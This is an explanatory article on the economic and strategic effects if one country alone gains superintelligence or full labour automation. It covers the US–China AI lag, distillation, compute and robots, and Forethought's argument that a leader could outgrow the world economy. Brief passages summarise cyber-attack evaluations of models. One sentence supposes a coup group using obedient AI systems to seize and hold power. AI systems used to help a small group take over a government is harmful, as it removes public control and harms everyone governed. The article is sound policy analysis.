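# What happens to other countries if one country alone gains superintelligence or automates all labour

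## What does it mean for one country to have superintelligence or automated labour alone?

In the usual version of the scenario, a few firms in the United States build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do any job a person can do, and nobody elsewhere knows how to build equally capable ones. The firms can set the price of access for foreign customers or refuse to sell it, and the US government can forbid sales abroad. An insurer in Leeds might then rent American AI systems to handle its claims, compete against insurers that do, or suddenly lose its access.

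No country is in that position today. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most claims about the scenario therefore describe what would happen if one country gained a lead of some length at a time when the best systems could do people's work.

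The leading country is the one that has superintelligence or automated labour while others do not. Its economy could grow so much faster than the others that their share of world production shrinks, even if none of them gets poorer. Its machines could take over the work that provides wages to people abroad and tax revenue to their governments. It could also use its advantage to build weapons, conduct cyber operations and gather intelligence at a level no other state can match.

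In the extreme case, a country would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called in 2014 a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from this definition. The term describes what an actor could do, whatever it intends, and the actor may be a state, a firm or some smaller group. Military dominance is the obvious route to such an advantage. Forethought examines another, in which a country outgrows all others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A lead that falls well short of either can still do other countries considerable harm.

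### Three capabilities that come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Full labour automation means that machines can do all paid work, mental and physical, more cheaply than people.

Sources define AGI differently. Forethought counts the automation of physical labour as part of the transition to AGI, while The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Two people who predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore be predicting quite different things for a country where most people do manual work.

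AGI and superintelligence are levels of skill at mental work. Full labour automation also requires machines that can do physical work and cost less than human workers. A system that matches a good accountant but costs more per hour to run will not displace the accountant. A superintelligence without robots could plan a harvest but would still need people to pick the crops. Full labour automation does not require superintelligence, because machines no better than an ordinary competent worker in each job would be enough, provided that they were cheap and could do physical work.

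There is some reason to expect office work to be automated before physical work, perhaps by years. A new version of a program can reach millions of users in a day, while building robots takes factories, materials and time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a similar pattern in research, with the largest speed-ups where progress comes from reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Work in factories, care homes and farms seems closer to drug development than to mathematics, so it may be automated later.

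During such an interval, the leading country would have abundant cognitive labour but too little physical labour. Forethought describes superintelligent American systems instructing workers in Germany on how to use existing German factories to build new machines, including robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place abroad even if the American lead is large. This conclusion is tentative, and no historical case is similar enough to test it. By this reasoning, the order of automation matters so much to other countries because they have something to bargain with while the leading country still needs their workers and factories. A country that mainly exports office work might lose its bargaining power early, at a time when its neighbour's factories are worth more than ever.

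### Alone in inventing, in owning or in using

Having these systems "alone" can mean that only one country's people know how to build them (sole invention), that only its firms own them and the chips and data centres they run on (sole ownership), or that only its people are allowed to use them (sole use). Discussions of the scenario often conflate these, though each can exist without the others and each harms other countries in a different way.

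Sole invention is the hardest to keep. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on the answer. Forethought judges that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Other countries get the same goods after a delay, and the harm to them depends on how long the delay lasts and what the inventor does in the meantime. A year spent on new weapons, or on building the next and better system, may harm rivals much more than a year spent selling better software, which would only irritate them.

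One country can be the sole owner of a product that is used widely abroad, as is already the case with some American products. Anthropic's *Economic Research* puts the US share of global use of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, at 21.6%, followed by India, then Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Nearly four fifths of use is therefore outside the US. At present the service is mostly a convenience to its users. If the same systems could do whole jobs, an employer in Pune or Manchester could replace its staff with a rented service without reducing output, and output might well rise. But part of the payroll would become a fee to an American owner, and the workers would lose their wages and their government the tax on those wages. How much money left the country would depend on the price of the service.

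Sole use is the harshest of the three. The closest existing measure is the American export controls on AI chips, which restrict their supply to certain foreigners. Forethought treats these controls as the possible beginning of a larger effort by the United States and its allies to keep AGI away from authoritarian states. Under a complete ban, employers in an excluded country would face American competitors with far lower costs, though they could not replace their own workers with the technology. The country's hospitals, laboratories and armed forces would also have to do without it.

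Reducing one of these harms can worsen another. Exclusion from the leading systems exposes a country's firms and defences, but a government that campaigns for access is also asking for competition with its workers. No single remedy addresses every harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, available to many parties within and across countries. The second proposal directly counters sole use. Spreading the hardware also helps, because a host government has some control over machines on its own soil, but if an American firm owns the data centre in Norway or France, the profits still go to that firm.

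### A firm's lead and a government's lead

"The United States leads in AI" is shorthand for saying that American companies own the leading systems. A company with the best product normally wants to sell it worldwide.

Forethought argues that American AI firms would compete fiercely to sell abroad, because abundant cognitive labour is worth more when combined with foreign workers, machines and raw materials. These sales would add to American output, but they would also give foreigners a chance to learn from the products, by training their own models on an AI's answers or taking a robot apart. A government seeking supremacy through the largest possible share of future world output might therefore block sales that would make the country richer today. The firms would then lose much of their revenue, and some of their customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

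How well another country fares under an American lead also depends on how many American companies share that lead. If one firm controls the supply, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains from trade. If several compete, Forethought thinks the German manufacturer who supplies the factory might keep most of the gains instead.

A firm can sell the use of a system while hiding how it works. In November 2026 Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind an outside study of its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of handing others a "roadmap" to go faster. The company has also built highly restricted computing clusters, Mathur reports, to make its models and techniques harder to steal. Left to itself,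 then, a firm tends towards sole ownership, in which it keeps its methods secret but sells customers the use of the system. Only a government is likely to want sole use by one country.

Firms sometimes hold back the product itself. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Such a pause keeps the models from American customers as well as foreign ones, so the company is ahead of its own country too. Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds this less likely than a country doing so but "strikingly plausible". The lead becomes a national one only if the government obtains something from the firm that other governments cannot, such as first access to new models or the power to decide who may buy them.

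### How close systems were by late 2026

AI developers' own measures of automation mostly cover AI research, because a system that could do that job unaided might build its own successor and speed up the automation of all other work. Anthropic's index of its research and development work uses a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude worked at that level in 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any measured area.

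Anthropic compiled the index from its own work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is too steep to be noise, but the 26% figure is Anthropic's estimate about its own product.

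METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better check on what this automation achieves. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmark tests had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. People still directed the work and used the models largely as research assistants.

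Other measures show larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures come from different months and measure different things, so they do not contradict a doubling. But the gains are smaller in measures closer to the final result, so a twelvefold gain in individual productivity may not mean a twelvefold gain in progress.

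Even the doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst handles the data, and it drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site. METR suggests the drop may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models could validly be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models have now ruled this out. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted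 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration seems likely from the public evidence, and a factor of two is a reasonable but uncertain central guess.

Anthropic's legal filings show the same gap between what it has seen and what it expects. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest released model did not meet this threshold, though it was uncertain in that assessment. The next day it declared that it had met the threshold, but it based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). At the end of the month Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's target date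 for an AI researcher is March 2028.

This evidence comes from AI research, where people work at computers and a test often shows within hours or days whether an idea was any good. It doesn't measure how well a machine can nurse a patient, wire a house or pick fruit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described AI abilities as "jagged", because leading systems answered expert science questions yet struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Some of those weaknesses will have shrunk since. Automating all labour would require them to almost disappear, and would also require very large numbers of cheap robots. The evidence from AI research is little help in predicting how soon either will happen. The report considered a slowdown, steady continuation and dramatic acceleration of progress all plausible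 up to 2030, and gave AI that speeds up AI research as an example of what might cause the acceleration.

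## How big could the lead be, and how long would it last?

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because some studies compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

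### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient, because the open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the gap rose to six months.

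The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so four months is probably too low an estimate. Epoch gives two other reasons to think so: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

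The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the test used. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, against 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models scored nearly the same on public high-school mathematics problems. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is six months older. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two, although private tests may exaggerate it when outside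 hosts run Chinese models badly.

The lead has been studied most closely in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore somewhat understates how far behind DeepSeek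 is.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its results suggested that open-weight models were catching up. It warned against extending the results to other capabilities, and against assuming that open-weight models would soon match the large jumps in cyber skill that closed models had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of the cyber gap, from October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch used a different method, so its estimate doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it gives little sign that the gap kept narrowing.

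Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, caught up with the best American models at some kinds of work but remained far behind at others. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some observers concluded in July that the gap had closed altogether. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* records. A week after the release, the British and American institutes tested the model together. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.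 Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the best models did so in about 20.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3%. That figure can't be converted into months, and it may hide a larger difference in ability if the test is one where every good model scores near the maximum. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag from a government test in April. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested in late November that the lag could reach nine months. Six or seven months seems a fair central estimate for released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, by the writer's own estimate, because American companies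 often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

All these figures give the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The lead, as defined in this subject, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 draws this distinction and points out that the forward-looking gap is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), talent and how much AI speeds up research.

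Even a lag that stays the same in months can conceal a widening gap in capability. Suppose that the amount of useful research a country's AI systems can do doubles every D months, and that the follower is L months behind on the same path. The leader's systems can then do 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower's. With a lag of six months, the advantage depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
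|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The lead may widen because AI can speed up AI research, which would move the leader down this table. The leader's models would do part of the work of building the next model, so it would arrive sooner. That model would be better at research, so the one after it would arrive sooner still. A follower would go through the same stages later, so at any given moment the leader would be improving faster.

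Suppose the leader's capability doubles in the first six months, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The leader completes seven doublings in just under 24 months. A follower that starts six months later on the same schedule has by then completed about four. The leader was twice as capable as the follower at month six and is now about eight times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind.

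A real follower might not keep up even that well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the companies with the most compute can also run more of the best models on their own research. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. A follower with fewer chips would have fewer automated researchers and less compute to run the experiments they propose, and its lag in months would grow too.

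The numbers in the illustration are invented, and the loop may not work this way. Research tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out. If doubling capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes twice as much research, that doubling takes a third longer than the last. Progress then slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips. The loop sustains itself only if research speeds up by more than its difficulty grows.

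There is little sign yet of a self-sustaining loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. Its Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, whereas a self-sustaining loop should make it rise faster and faster. The best evidence of acceleration is METR's later estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but people were still directing that work. A large boost from AI tools that then levelled off could also produce a single doubling. The need for experiments also limits the pace, because they take up most of the compute spending at AI companies and a thousand automated researchers would have to share the same chips.

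If progress slows down for everyone, a six-month lag matters less every year, and the leading country may gain little from having been first.

### What closes the gap, and what it would cost to stop

Chinese companies keep up partly because American companies are ahead of them. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. It reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference of about 6.5 months to distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs. The evidence for this is scarce and comes partly from experiments with a single DeepSeek model. If the estimate is roughly right, the American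 lead would be about twice as long without distillation, even without any feedback loop.

Distillation works because copying answers takes much less compute than discovering them. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains a smaller or weaker model to produce similar ones. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, close to R1's own 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A model trained this way may also do poorly on subjects that the copied answers didn't cover, and the developer still has to train it by trial and error.

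The leader can make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers obtaining 90–99% less data, but it expects them to find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these resellers sell their users' conversations as training data. Coding is particularly hard to protect. The customer has to see the code and the commands the model runs, and can test whether the code works, so hiding the reasoning hinders distillation less.

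A company could stop nearly all distillation by selling only to customers it trusts, or by not selling its best models at all, but either would lose it much of its foreign revenue. Delaying release is a milder option. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation gains Chinese developers about six months, and American companies wait six months longer to release new models, the followers have about six months' less progress to learn from and the true gap may hardly change.

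Competitors can learn a leader's methods without buying them, even when few details are public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. The leader's companies have largely stopped publishing their methods, but competitors still learn from their releases what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several competitors built similar models within months. Copying still takes time, however. Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. The leader also learns from its rivals' papers and open models. Forethought's argument that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world depends heavily on whether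 know-how would still spread this quickly after AGI.

Researchers who move between countries take methods with them, though so far the movement has favoured the United States. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that Chinese-origin researchers make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. The American government could bar them from sensitive work to prevent leaks, but it would exclude more than a third of the country's top AI researchers even though fairly few of them leave.

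Spying could close a lead fastest, because a thief who obtains a model's weights gets the finished product. Companies can respond by isolating computers and restricting access, as Anthropic has, but this slows their own researchers. It is very hard for outsiders to know how well such defences work against a determined state, since a successful theft might never become public.

Open weights matter most to countries that are not in the race. A British hospital or an Indian software firm can download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own hardware, and no foreign government can take that copy away. The United States could forbid its own companies to release weights, but this would do little while Chinese companies publish stronger open models. So how far most middle powers (influential states that build no frontier models of their own) lag behind depends as much on decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou as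 on those in Washington. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If the other Chinese developers followed, a country without frontier models could fall years behind even if the gap between the United States and China stayed the same.

### Compute is slower to copy

A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. If it has a sixteenth as much compute as the country it stole from, it can run very roughly a sixteenth as many copies. For full labour automation, this matters as much as the model's quality, because the number of copies determines how much work the country can automate.

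The ratio of 16 has been used for two different quantities. ChinaTalk applies it to the leading companies and includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to the two countries as wholes. Other comparisons also put American companies ahead. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Google as the largest holder of AI computing power in April 2026.

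More compute lengthens the lead, but each addition helps less than the last. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months. The United States would have to go from 16 to 32 times China's compute to gain another three months. For the same reason, smuggled or rented chips help China less than one would expect from their number.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that most of it goes to industry and that power can't replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks. Cheap power does make less efficient chips less expensive to run. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls keep the best chips out and domestic production is hard to expand quickly. After that, it expects China's chances of catching up in chipmaking to grow.

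American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. An American lead in compute is therefore partly shared with allies, who could in principle use their position as leverage.

### Minds in one country, robots in another

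The United States is ahead in frontier models, but China installs about half of the world's new industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted roughly 542,000 installations worldwide in 2024, about 295,000 of them in China. Most of these machines repeat a fixed movement on a production line and could not clean a house or lay a cable. The figures are better evidence that China can build and use machines in large numbers than that it leads in general-purpose robots.

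That capacity could still decide who automates physical work first. Models are getting better at the reasoning such work needs. Epoch AI reports that scores on a test of interpreting photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones. If a Chinese manufacturer can put a seven-month-old model into a million robots, and an American rival has a better model but few robots, China might automate its factories first while the United States automates its offices. Neither country alone would then have automated all labour, and each would have something the other wanted. The split might not last, because a superintelligence could help its owner design robots and the factories to make them.

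In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Pavel and colleagues describe eight possible futures and treat the centralisation of AGI development as a main influence on which countries gain. Their scenarios are more varied than most discussion of the subject, which assumes one leader in everything. If only a few projects can get the money and compute required, the United States or China could pull far ahead of everyone else. If many organisations can develop AGI, power spreads more widely and governments find it harder to control what others do with the technology. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The present evidence fits neither extreme, since only a handful of companies train the frontier models, but about half a year later almost anyone with enough chips can run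 something similar.

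## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country would outgrow the rest of the world if its economy became larger than all the others combined and kept growing faster until they produced almost nothing by comparison. The United States, the largest economy today, produces about a quarter of world output. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in August 2025 that AI could raise the leading country's share far above that. He called the argument speculative and held its conclusions tentatively. He considered only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

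### Why faster growth favours the larger economy

If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. In Davidson's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one. If both double every 30 years, the American economy will still be eight times as large in 2100, although the difference in dollars will be much greater. Shares of world output shift only when growth rates differ. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, puts the European Union's share at 27% in 1980 and 14% in 2025. The share fell because most of the EU's members grew more slowly than other countries.

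Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Davidson expects this to happen once machines can do both mental and physical work. At present a country can use its output to build more factories but not to create more workers, and the shortage of workers limits what the factories produce. With AI and robots it could build workers too, and they would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers. That loop alone might give fast growth at a steady rate. The rate would rise because some of the machines would do research, making each generation more productive than the last.

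Davidson illustrates the effect with an equation for a country that neither trades nor copies foreign technology:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is the country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k determines how strongly growth depends on size. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose world output starts at 100 and k is 1/6000. If the leader starts with 60 and the rest of the world with 40, the leader initially grows at 1% per period and the rest at 0.67%. The table shows what happens next, and what happens if the leader starts with only 25.

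| Starting sizes | Time | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 60, others 40 | 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| | 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| | 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| Leader 25, others 75 | 50 | 32 | 200 | 14% |
| | 70 | 35 | 600 | 6% |
| | 79 | 37 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

Most of the divergence in output shares comes late. A leader that starts with 60% of world output gains only seven percentage points in the first 50 periods, so for a long time this would look like ordinary growth. At t = 100 the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so real growth must stop following the equation before then. Davidson's argument requires only that growth keeps accelerating long enough for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world.

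He estimates in a footnote that, at today's growth rate of about 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it. If the follower stays 14 years behind until both economies double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as large as the follower's and produce more than 99% of their combined output. Similarly, the gap in AI capability between two countries can widen even if the follower stays the same number of years behind.

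One weakness of the equation is that it includes only the size of an economy. India's economy is much larger than Switzerland's, but the average Swiss worker produces far more, and it isn't obvious that India's growth would start accelerating first. A large economy with old technology may be further behind than you would expect from its total output.

### Trade, and why half of world output matters

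Davidson considers four objections, the first of which is that countries trade. If the rest of the world trades freely, it behaves more like one large economy than many small ones, so the leader should be compared with the whole bloc. The United States would then be like the leader with 25 in the table, and would become insignificant if it acted alone while the others accelerated together.

The other countries have to combine, however. If their 75 units were split among five closed economies of 15 each, the leader with 25 would reach half of world output at t = 200 and 77% at t = 230.

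Davidson replies that trade makes it harder for the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, but not impossible. A country with more than half of world output could pull away from the others even without trading with them, so it could insist on terms that preserved its lead. A country with a quarter of world output could not insist on such terms, because it would fall behind if talks failed. Davidson thinks the natural bargain in that case would divide the gains so that every country's share of world output stayed about the same. He notes that trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

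He uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that a leading country could come to produce more than half of world output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. He then applies an eightfold increase to American output and holds the rest of the world constant, because multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give an impossible 200%. The United States now produces one unit for every three produced elsewhere. An eightfold increase would make that ratio 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11 of the total, or about 73%. China, which he puts at 20% of world output, now produces one unit for every four produced elsewhere. The same increase would make its ratio 8 to 4, giving it two thirds of the total.

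The precedent is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Factories and steam engines began to transform British industry only in the second half of the eighteenth century, so growth measured from 1500 probably includes some that had nothing to do with them. Britain also started so small that it could multiply its share of world output while selling to a vastly larger world, whereas the United States would have to do so in a world economy only three times its own size. By 1900, when Britain had 8% of world output, industrial methods had spread so far that the American economy was already larger than Britain's.

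However, the United States could reach half of world output without fully matching Britain's performance, because its economy would only need to grow threefold relative to the rest of the world. The Industrial Revolution makes a change of that size believable for a country that is first with a major technology. But it provides little evidence about what happens after a country passes 50%, because no industrial power did so.

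A group of allies could reach the threshold sooner. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. The American government has already assembled a partnership on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, whose members include Japan, which makes chip-making equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The partnership is still far from being a bloc that excludes all other countries.

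### Self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

Davidson's model treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different products, and no country makes all of them. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could expand chip production again. American AI spending already benefits foreign suppliers for this reason. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that first-quarter growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the main exporters of AI hardware, beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth elsewhere fell 0.3 points short.

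Davidson accepts that ending trade would badly damage the leader's economy but thinks the leader might do it anyway. If the United States produced more than half of world output, and ending all trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the United States would still produce more than half and could still outgrow the others. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover within two years. It might avoid the loss by threatening to end trade and negotiating better terms, or by gradually reducing its dependence on trade, which Davidson considers especially plausible.

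This reply assumes that both sides would suffer about equally. If foreign suppliers held the one machine that the leader could not replace, the leader might lose much more than they did. The reply also seems to understate the political difficulty, since people who have lost two thirds of their income, even for a year, may not care much about their country's share of world output in the next decade.

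Davidson is less confident that he can answer the objection that inventions spread to other countries through sale, copying, theft or publication (technological diffusion). Poorer countries have often grown quickly by adopting technology that richer ones had to invent.

The leading country's own companies would make it hard to stop its technology from spreading. When an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both firms gain. Other European engineers may learn from the machine, which erodes the American lead, but neither firm bears that loss. The US government could in principle allow only sales in which foreigners paid enough to make up for the lost secrets. It would have to judge this for a huge number of transactions while American exporters lobbied against the restrictions. Davidson adds that many Americans would dislike a policy that made both other democracies and themselves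 poorer for the sake of supremacy.

He suggests two groups that might try anyway. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, then block any trade that helped rivals. The United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian states by extending the current export controls on chips. He considers the alliance more likely.

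Even a determined government would struggle to keep its country's lead if most production were abroad. Robots built in Germany, for example, would build the next generation there, so the industry would stay spread across the world. But Davidson leaves open whether American companies could gradually buy up those factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy American products. Either would preserve much of the lead without a ban on trade.

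The last objection Davidson considers is that such a bloc would set a precedent for splitting again. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that people often take such risks, as coup plotters do, and that members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other answers, that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together and that a single country has a government to stop parts of it from breaking away.

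The point about government applies only to a single country, but Davidson thinks an alliance is more likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world. An alliance would need to keep nearly all its members to stay above half of world output. By his figures, the EU provides 15 percentage points of the alliance's 50.5% share, so if it left, the remaining members would have little more than a third of world output.

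Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### Would a lead of six months be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overstates how hard it would be for the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. In comments on the essay, he argued that even a small country could do it if it had a large enough head start in superintelligence and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thinks a lead of years would certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be.

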